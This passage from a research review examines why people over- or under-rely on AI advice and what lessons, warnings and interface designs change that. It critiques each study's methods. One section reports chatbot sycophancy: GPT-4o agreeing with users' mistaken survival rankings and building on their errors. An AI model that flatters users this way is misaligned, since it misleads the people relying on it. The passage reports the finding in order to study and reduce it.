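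The researchers ran a second study with 452 people and offered a bonus for accurate estimates, in case participants in the first had not bothered to think about their scores. On average, the 245 people who used ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and estimated they had solved 17.1. The 207 who worked without it solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four problems, so in this study AI raised people's scores but did not make their estimates more or less accurate.

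Much of the error with AI seems to have come from overestimating the tool. After the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, four more than it did. About 59% described trusting it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article about the research, reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, proposes that people also misjudge their ability because AI can hide a clue to it. A novice's essay usually reads like a novice's, but one she writes with AI may read like an expert's.

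At the end of the first study, participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of .21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Self-ratings of critical appraisal and practical skill were not reliably linked to overestimation. None of the three ratings was associated with a higher score or a better sense of which answers were right.

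The evidence is too weak to show that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the university's article. People who rate their technical knowledge generously probably rate their test performance generously too, whatever they know. The people who worked without AI never filled in the questionnaire, so nobody can tell whether those with high self-ratings also overestimate themselves without AI. The others filled it in just after the task, and feeling that they had done well may have raised their knowledge ratings.

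### Tested literacy and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They mostly measured literacy with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. When they asked 301 online participants to predict the result, 64% expected the opposite.

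One of the studies asked 234 students whether and how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. Answers ran from 1, not using it, to 5, submitting its text unchanged. Students who got five more of the 25 test questions right gave answers about a quarter of a point lower on average. Submitting the text unchanged is close to overreliance, since it involves no checking, but the students were only saying what they would do.

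Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who do not know how it works. In their survey of 1,006 Americans, people with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically explained part of their preference for AI over a human. Optimism about AI did not. In a separate sample of 1,000, people with lower scores thought AI was less capable and feared its effects on humanity more, yet were still slightly keener to use it. People who knew more were less afraid, which fits the optimism of the experts in Pew's surveys.

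People with lower scores preferred AI more for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while people with higher scores preferred it more for tasks that seem to need only abilities people share with machines, such as logic.

The link with actual use is also narrower than the article's title suggests. In one study, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and the researchers averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, analysed the same data separately for each tool. For less common products, such as image generators and AI health apps, people one standard deviation higher in AI literacy had about a third lower odds of having used the tool at all. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, he found no clear link after adjusting for demographic differences, but a modest one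 with the adjustments Tully and colleagues had used. So people who know least about AI may be more likely to try less common AI products, but there is little sign that they use chatbots much more than others do.

### How far the findings conflict

These studies used different measures of knowledge and compared them with different outcomes.

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Outcome | Result for people who know more |
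|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly familiarity and experience, plus a short quiz | Changing an answer after AI advice | More switching up to a point, then less |
| Kahn and colleagues | Similar items, with more weight on the quiz | Following wrong AI advice | Cadets did so less, but knowledge had no detectable effect of its own |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-ratings | Overestimating one's own score | Slightly more overestimation |
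| Tully and colleagues | Mostly tests | Willingness to use AI | Less willingness, except for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities |

The clearest apparent conflict concerns the people who know least about AI, who were wary of its advice about aircraft but keen to use it in most of the studies by Tully and colleagues. The type of task may explain the difference. The aircraft task, matching a picture against a list of features, does not seem to need human qualities, and Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew less preferred AI less for tasks of that kind. The measures may also explain it, because most of the score in the aircraft study came from exposure to AI, and people who like AI seek out more of it. Willingness to use a tool is also different from accepting what it produces, since a person can use a chatbot every day and check every answer. In Hossain's survey of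 382 undergraduates, self-reported literacy predicted how students relied on AI, while belief in its usefulness predicted how much they relied on it.

The overconfidence result is about people who believe they understand AI. It does not contradict the other results, because self-ratings barely track tested knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues found among teachers. Some of these people do understand AI, and a study that also tested them could show whether only those who don't are overconfident.

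Skill at the task itself may matter as much as knowledge of AI. In the aircraft experiment, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. That gap is about as large as any between people with different levels of AI background, although practice scores had no detectable effect on following wrong advice in the West Point regression. An employer choosing someone to supervise an AI system would learn little from asking candidates how well they understand AI, and more from giving them real cases from the job, with some wrong advice mixed in, and counting how often they accept right and wrong advice.

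## Randomised trials of teaching people about AI

Only randomised trials of teaching can show whether a course on AI would make civilians as careful as West Point cadets, because comparing cadets with the public can't isolate the effect of a course. Few of these trials have measured reliance on AI, and those that have are small and mostly test people straight after the lesson. Several studies of trained people have no untaught group.

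### Lessons that people read

The earliest trials had encouraging results. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) summarises two of them. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people relied less on AI when they shouldn't after reading a short warning that an AI model performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The second result is more valuable, because a fall in overreliance alone may only mean that people trust all AI advice less.

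Puppart and Aru were not sure that these results would carry over to chatbots, because earlier experiments had used simulated AI systems and mostly university students. In October 2024 they ran their own trial with final-year pupils in Estonia, which plans to use AI systems in its schools. Of the 72 schools they invited, ten took part, and 42 pupils finished. They excluded one pupil who had rushed the whole questionnaire and five who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which left 36. The reading-time rule removed careless pupils only from the group that got the lesson, which should have made the lesson look better than it was.

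The 36 pupils were randomly split into 19 who read the full lesson and 17 who read only its opening, a general introduction to ChatGPT. The full lesson explained that ChatGPT writes by predicting the next word, gave advice on prompts and listed ChatGPT's weaknesses, with screenshots of real mistakes in arithmetic, logic and Estonian history. It told pupils to ask a question more than once, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full lesson and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

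Each pupil then tackled eight puzzles from a maths contest for younger children. Every puzzle came with an answer ChatGPT had given, right in four cases and wrong in four. The pupil either used that answer or picked one of four others.

Pupils who had read the full lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1%, and that difference was significant. By the ratio that Bo and colleagues use, taught pupils followed right answers 1.30 times as often as wrong ones, and untaught pupils 1.45 times. The lesson seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

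Puppart and Aru suggest that the lesson may have failed to reduce overreliance because pupils already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Pupils who took the lesson said they had learned more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but hardly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru find the rise in underreliance harder to explain. They consider whether a general aversion to ChatGPT caused it, but think that would have lowered overreliance as well.

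Aversion fits the results better than the researchers acknowledge. Overreliance fell by 7 points, but the sample was so small that the true change could plausibly be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. That range includes an 18-point fall, which would match the rise in underreliance. The lesson also warned pupils that ChatGPT can get even simple maths and logic problems wrong, and it took one of its examples from the archive of the same contest. A pupil who believed this warning had good grounds to reject ChatGPT's answers to maths puzzles, including the correct ones.

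Taking longer did not help pupils tell right answers from wrong ones either. Those who spent more time on wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), but those who spent more time on right answers rejected more of them (.35). The lesson had no detectable effect on how long pupils took.

### When a warier user makes fewer mistakes

In the Estonian trial ChatGPT was right half the time, because the researchers had chosen the puzzles that way. Whether a lesson like theirs does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right in ordinary use. Call that share *p*. For every 100 answers from the AI, the lesson prevents 7.2 × (1 − *p*) cases of overreliance and causes 17.7 × *p* cases of underreliance. The two balance when

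*p* = 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 17.7) ≈ 0.29

The table applies the pupils' measured error rates to AI systems of different accuracy. At those rates, taught pupils would make fewer misplaced decisions than untaught ones only if the AI were right less than about 29% of the time, and hardly anyone would keep using a tool that inaccurate.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Misplaced decisions per 100, taught | Misplaced decisions per 100, untaught |
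|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46 | 47 |
| 50% | 43 | 38 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 |
| 90% | 38 | 23 |

The extra wariness does more harm when the AI is more accurate. This calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the lesson would still be worthwhile if the first error were more than about 22 times as bad as the second. That could be true for drug doses but is unlikely for homework.

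The sample is so small that the 29% figure is only an illustration. The rise in underreliance could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 33. If the lesson cut overreliance by 27 points and raised underreliance by only 2, it would reduce misplaced decisions even with an AI that is right nine times out of ten. If it raised overreliance, it would increase misplaced decisions however accurate the AI was.

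Pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, but in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer. Pupils who rejected a right answer were certain to get the puzzle wrong, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. Outside the experiment, a pupil who distrusts a correct answer may still work it out for herself, so underreliance would usually do less harm than it did here.

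### A workshop in a French school

A longer lesson with practice had better results in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at one French middle school. Pupils in the workshop group spent two hours learning how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They discussed faulty answers together, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

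Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information that the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this.

The workshop group used 51.5% of the poor prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the other group. For good prompts the difference was smaller (74.4% against 79.2%) and not statistically significant. So these pupils, unlike the Estonian pupils, were wary mostly of poor prompts, although the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this pattern. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on the quality of the prompt.

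The workshop group's final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3 for the untrained group. Untrained pupils tended to do worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, while workshop pupils did not. Telling pupils to be sceptical of a suggested prompt could therefore backfire if they don't know what a good one contains.

This was not a randomised trial. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop or the comparison group according to their timetables, so one group may have had stronger science pupils or a better teacher. The results also leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would look better than it was. These problems could easily explain a one-point gap in the final scores, but they are less likely to explain why one group asked follow-up questions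 twice as often as the other.

### Practice at catching mistakes

The French result suggests that practice makes teaching effective, but practice did not help in the experiment reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024). The 234 participants read hotel reviews and judged whether real guests had written them. After a first guess, each participant saw an AI system's verdict, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and gave a final answer. The system was right on 80% of the reviews.

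Three of the four groups first practised on eight other reviews. They decided whether the AI was right and corrected its highlighting where they thought it was misleading, then saw how well they had done. People who practised relied on the AI less than those who had not, and no more appropriately, although He and colleagues had expected the practice to teach them when to trust it.

The likely reason is that the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews. He and colleagues chose that rate to encourage a critical attitude and to avoid giving away how accurate the system was. Participants who saw its mistakes early in practice went on to underestimate it. An instructor who fills a lesson with AI mistakes to make it memorable could cause the same problem, and the Estonian lesson, which showed screenshots of AI errors, may have done so.

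In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He et al. argue that overestimating one's own competence can also hinder appropriate reliance on AI. They suspect that participants who overrated themselves were especially quick to dismiss the AI. Teaching people about AI does little if their main mistake is misjudging their own ability.

A third kind of practice concerns how people put questions to a chatbot. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They recruited 60 people, aged 50 on average, who had little experience of chatbots, and asked them to rank items by importance in survival problems. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

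All participants watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. They were then randomly assigned to watch a second video, either with general advice on writing prompts (28 people) or with advice on avoiding sycophancy (32 people). The advice on avoiding sycophancy was to keep one's own assumptions out of the prompt, ask the chatbot for criticism and request evidence.

The sycophancy training made GPT-4o much less likely to put a user's mistaken item at the same position in its own ranking. But it repeated users' mistaken items about as often as before, just in other positions. Neither video led to more accurate final rankings. The quality of the advice depended strongly on users' first rankings, because GPT-4o tended to build on their mistakes instead of correcting them.

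Checking a chatbot's answer is less useful when the chatbot is only repeating what the user told it, because she may take its agreement with her own view as confirmation. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that teaching people to write better prompts may not be enough, and that the systems need to change. But everyone in their study received some teaching, so they could only compare two lessons with each other and with people's earlier performance.

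### Doctors after twenty hours of training

The 44 doctors in Pakistan who took part in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had far more AI training than anyone in the studies above. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The entry rules, which FindATrial reproduces in *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, also required the training to include hands-on practice.

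In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. No one had to consult ChatGPT, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

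Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, scores on the three cases with flawed recommendations probably fell by considerably more than 14 points.

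The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training changed it. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the loss; if they would have lost 14, it had no effect; and if they would have lost 5, it made doctors too trusting. Measuring the course's effect would require randomly assigning doctors to take it or not, then giving both groups flawed and unflawed advice.

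The same limit applies to a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which gave 60 doctors in Pakistan training in AI and then randomly gave some of them access to a language model. Doctors with the model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have rejected or changed some of its good advice. In the other trial, doctors with training in AI appear to have made the opposite mistake and relied too much on bad advice.

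The large benefit in the Pakistan trial cannot be credited to the training with confidence, because neither that trial nor an earlier one that found almost no benefit randomised who was trained. The earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did not select its 50 physicians for training in AI. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The trials also differed in their doctors. Those in Pakistan who worked without a model scored only 42.6%, so a model had far more room to help them.

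Medical students also have difficulty recognising when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seemed to notice that it had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved. This study also had no untaught group, and the students may have done worse without the lecture.

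One response is to give trained doctors more help when they make a decision, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 doctors.

### Teaching which questions are risky

The largest trial taught people which questions to ask a chatbot, but not how to check its answers. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, recruited 619 Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and analysed results from 592. Participants were randomly assigned to watch an animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, look at images with similar content, or see neither. They then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

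Three of the questions were riskier, such as asking whether symptoms called for a visit to the doctor or what a blood test result meant. People's average rating of their willingness to use ChatGPT for these was 3.12 among those who had seen no lesson, 2.69 among those who had seen the images and 2.42 among those who had watched the animation. Ratings for safer questions, such as learning about a health condition, were about 3.9 in all three groups. Unlike the Estonian lesson, this one lowered willingness for the riskier questions without lowering it for the safer ones. Both versions also lowered people's general trust in ChatGPT.

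The lesson described which kinds of question were riskier, and participants then rated those same kinds, so some may have repeated what they had just learned instead of reporting what they would do. Ayre and colleagues caution that changes in intention may not become changes in behaviour. They also doubt that people would pay as much attention to the animation on social media, where nobody requires them to keep watching.

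Even if people followed the advice, the benefit would depend on what they did instead. Someone with chest pain who calls a doctor instead of asking ChatGPT is probably safer, but someone who cannot afford a doctor and asks nobody may not be. The advice will also go out of date. The animation reflected what ChatGPT could do in the first half of 2024, and Ayre and colleagues note that ChatGPT later became able to draw on real sources, which overcame some of its main weaknesses.

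Other experiments also suggest that a short lesson can change what people believe about AI, or about themselves, more easily than what they do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a short video that presented language models as companions made people more likely to think that the models had abilities such as forming intentions. The video had mixed effects on how much people relied on a model's answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), whose main purpose was to help people resist persuasion by AI, participants who had role-played as a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. Self-ratings track tested knowledge only weakly, so this result is little evidence of whether participants would catch a chatbot's mistakes.

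### Why some lessons worked better than others

The studies with a comparison group differ in almost every respect, which makes it hard to say what causes a lesson to succeed.

| Study | Teaching | Time before the test | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | None | Accepting right and wrong answers | More underreliance, no clear change in overreliance |
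| He and colleagues | Practice on 8 cases | None | Accepting right and wrong advice | Less reliance overall, no more appropriate |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Videos on AI and prompting | None | Accuracy after discussion with a chatbot | Less direct copying by the chatbot, no gain in accuracy |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | None | Stated intentions | Less willingness to ask risky questions only |
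| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | 2-hour workshop with practice | 2 days | Use of prompts, follow-up questions and scores | More follow-up questions, slightly higher scores |

The length of the lessons alone does not explain the results. Morrill and Noetel's text took about as long to read as Puppart and Aru's, but only Morrill and Noetel's reduced both kinds of error. The two-hour workshop did better than most of the short lessons, but its pupils were not randomly assigned, and no study has compared the 20-hour course with no course.

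Practice helps explain the trials' results only when we consider what people practised. The French pupils practised responding to answers that seemed inadequate, for example by rewording the prompt or asking again. In the study by He and colleagues, participants practised deciding whether the AI was right, using an unusually bad sample of its work. A review by Albarracín and colleagues found that practice with feedback changes behaviour more than information does, but practice on unrepresentative cases can teach the wrong behaviour.

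A better explanation may be that lessons work when learners can apply them without knowing the right answer. Anyone can ask a follow-up question or decide not to consult a chatbot about chest pain, but spotting the flaw in a maths puzzle or a diagnosis takes knowledge of maths or medicine. This would explain why lessons changed people's prompts, follow-up questions and choice of questions, but seldom helped them reject wrong answers while keeping right ones. Chiang and Yin's text also fits, since it described a kind of situation in which to expect mistakes. Morrill and Noetel's result fits less well, and a larger repeat of their trial with a current chatbot would test the explanation well.

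No study in the table tested people more than two days after the lesson. Pupils may forget the advice over a summer, or drop the habit of asking follow-up questions once nobody is observing them. They may also learn a lot from months of ordinary AI use, so a gap between taught and untaught groups could close even if nobody forgets anything.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), an entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, describes a trial designed to measure more lasting effects. The researcher randomly assigned 24 vocational school classes in Chongqing, China, with 480 students in total. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions, some classes practised a five-step procedure for making decisions, with steps such as reviewing the evidence and comparing alternatives, and received fewer prompts each week. Some classes with the procedure and some without it also had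 access to a chatbot. The researcher tested students after withdrawing the support, again some time later, and on a set of AI recommendations that included correct ones and several kinds of flawed ones. To score on that set, a student had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a suitable judgment and explain it.

The registry entry gives no results. The researcher registered the trial only in August 2026, after it had finished, so readers cannot confirm from the entry that he chose the outcomes in advance. Students also dropped out unevenly. The groups with the chatbot had 120 students each. In the group that had learned the procedure, 114 students took the test of reliance on AI advice, compared with 103 in the group that had not.

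## Trials of warnings and product design

A lesson about AI helps only if people remember it when they need it. A warning or redesigned screen appears while they are reading the AI's answer and can include information about that answer. Researchers have tested disclaimers, confidence ratings, and interfaces that delay or withhold advice. Several of these led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too.

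### A traffic light for doctors

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors who had already trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and a rating of each recommendation, displayed as a number and a red, orange or green light.

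Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true gain could be very small, or nearly as large as the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial with trained doctors. The markers didn't know which group each doctor was in, and the researchers had registered this score as their main outcome before recruiting anyone.

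According to the trial's registered protocol, the researchers set the rating by asking three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, how confident they were in each recommendation and averaging the answers. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three models reported full confidence. GPT-5.1 had also written the recommendations, so only two of the three raters were independent.

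The headline result does not separate cases where the rating was right from cases where it was wrong. A wrong rating would encourage doctors to reject good advice if the light was red, or to accept bad advice if the light was reassuring. Averaging the models' ratings can produce false reassurance even when one model gives a bad recommendation a low rating. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%, two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95 and the third rates it at 55. The average is 82, so the light is orange, the same colour as for a recommendation that all three rate at 95. The doctor could see a sign of the problem only in the number.

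Doctors who trust a signal may follow it even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust. After that, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. A confidence light that is nearly always right might have a similar effect when it is wrong.

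Planted errors may also make the traffic light look better than it is. A person wrote or requested them, so they were not necessarily the kind of mistake a language model makes by itself. If ChatGPT gets a case wrong because of a gap in what it learned, GPT-5.1 probably has the same gap, and the other two models may share it.

The benchmark figure raises a different problem, because people respond to an AI's stated accuracy even when its real accuracy differs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed an AI more when researchers claimed it was highly accurate and less when they claimed it was not, although its real accuracy never changed. In the doctors' trial, half of the recommendations were flawed, so a benchmark figure probably overstated their quality. Doctors saw the figure and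 the light together, so the trial cannot show whether the figure helped, hindered or had no effect.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

A fixed disclaimer is much easier to provide than a rating for each answer. Bo and colleagues compared a fixed disclaimer with two other designs in their experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time.

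Some participants saw plain advice. Others saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with highlighting on the words to which GPT-4o had assigned the lowest probability. The rest saw the reasoning without the conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

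| What people saw | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

People followed less of the unhelpful advice under all three designs. With highlighting and withheld answers, they also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice, though with about 100 people in each group, those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio, and the evidence for that is modest because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for the number.

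In the jar task, the disclaimer lost its advantage and no design significantly improved the ratio. Withholding the answer had the worst effect. People then followed unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but they also followed helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, counting any move towards the advice as following it. No design significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

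The disclaimer may have worked better on the logic questions because people could act on it. They could reread the passage to check an argument, but they couldn't count the jelly beans hidden in the middle of a photographed jar. Lessons on AI also seem to help less when people can't check the answer.

The disclaimer's effect may also wear off. Each participant saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, whereas a regular chatbot user sees it every day. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. They suggest showing warnings only when errors are likely, but that requires knowing which answers are doubtful, which the doctors' traffic light was meant to indicate.

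Developers can also have a model explain its answer, but this often doesn't help users. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people checking information that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people check quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that getting users to check for themselves is more promising.

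According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased people's trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while links to sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A likely reason is that a source lets readers check the answer against something outside the model, while an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

### Making people think first

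Another approach is to change when the AI's advice appears. Designers call interface steps that make people think for themselves "cognitive forcing functions." A program might show a doctor the AI's diagnosis only after she enters her own, after a delay of a few seconds, or when she asks for it. The aim is to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her judgment towards it.

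Kokje and colleagues tested designs of this kind on people in Germany, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, which they did for 27% of pairs. They followed the verdict more readily when they had asked for it than when it was on screen from the start, but they missed correct verdicts that they hadn't asked for. Overall, they were no more accurate than when the verdict was always visible.

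In a second experiment, people could ask how similar the AI rated the two faces. They seem to have asked mainly when they already doubted its verdict, and they then followed the verdict less often, even when it was right. In the third, people saw the verdict only if it contradicted their first answer. They got 93.2% of pairs right, which was better than without AI but not significantly different from when the verdict was always shown.

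The figures from the third experiment imply that, when the AI contradicted them, people switched to its verdict about 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad much better than people in Bo and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the evidence was in front of them, but they still rejected about 41% of the corrections that would have helped. The design also gave people no prompt to reconsider when they and the AI made the same mistake, which happened in 1.9% of trials.

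*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and the AI assess a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without having seen the AI's answer, so nobody has to judge the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

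Most of the gain came from correcting underreliance. People adopted the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it was right and contradicted their own answer. A second person working independently reached the AI's answer in 71% of such cases. Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, the procedure does better than ordinary advice overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and across these datasets it was right 77% of the time.

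Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset, so this approach would require more staff. Recombining old decisions also cannot show how people would behave in a clinic that worked this way. A doctor who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement might take less care over her own answer.

### Wrong answers and raised confidence

Asking people to answer first assumes that they have a view of their own. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied questions on which people mostly don't. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions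 wrong.

In one experiment, access to AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% of the questions to 3%. Across the experiments that didn't pay people for accuracy, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who weren't paid for accuracy rated theirs at an average of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

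Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had little way of knowing that. Someone used to chatbots that answer most questions correctly could reasonably expect this one to know about films, and the unpaid experiments had no penalty for wrong answers. Participants relied on the advice too much given how often it was wrong, but their strategy may still have been reasonable. Newer models that the researchers tried got most of the questions right, so the experiments show how people treat wrong answers but not how often people will get them.

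Three of the experiments tested whether people would take more care if mistakes cost them money. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment that reminded them of these payments and losses at every question, payment raised the share of "I don't know" responses with AI from 2% to 8% and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Paid participants without AI answered "I don't know" 41% of the time. If these shares are out of all six questions, as they appear to be, the average paid participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

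Payment also led people to consult the AI slightly less, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a news report on the research, concludes that payment barely helped. That is a fair description of its effect on "I don't know" answers, but in the last experiment, where advice appeared automatically, payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

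*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles where it was available. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 among people with access to the chatbot and 65 among those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

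In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92% compared with 88%. This is one of the few treatments that reduced overreliance without making people reject more good advice.

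Feedback may have mattered more than payment, since it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, and payment without feedback had smaller effects in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. But the two teams used different questions, and Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback. With both, people still followed 58% of the wrong answers. Feedback is also hard to reproduce outside a laboratory, because something other than the chatbot has to check its answers.

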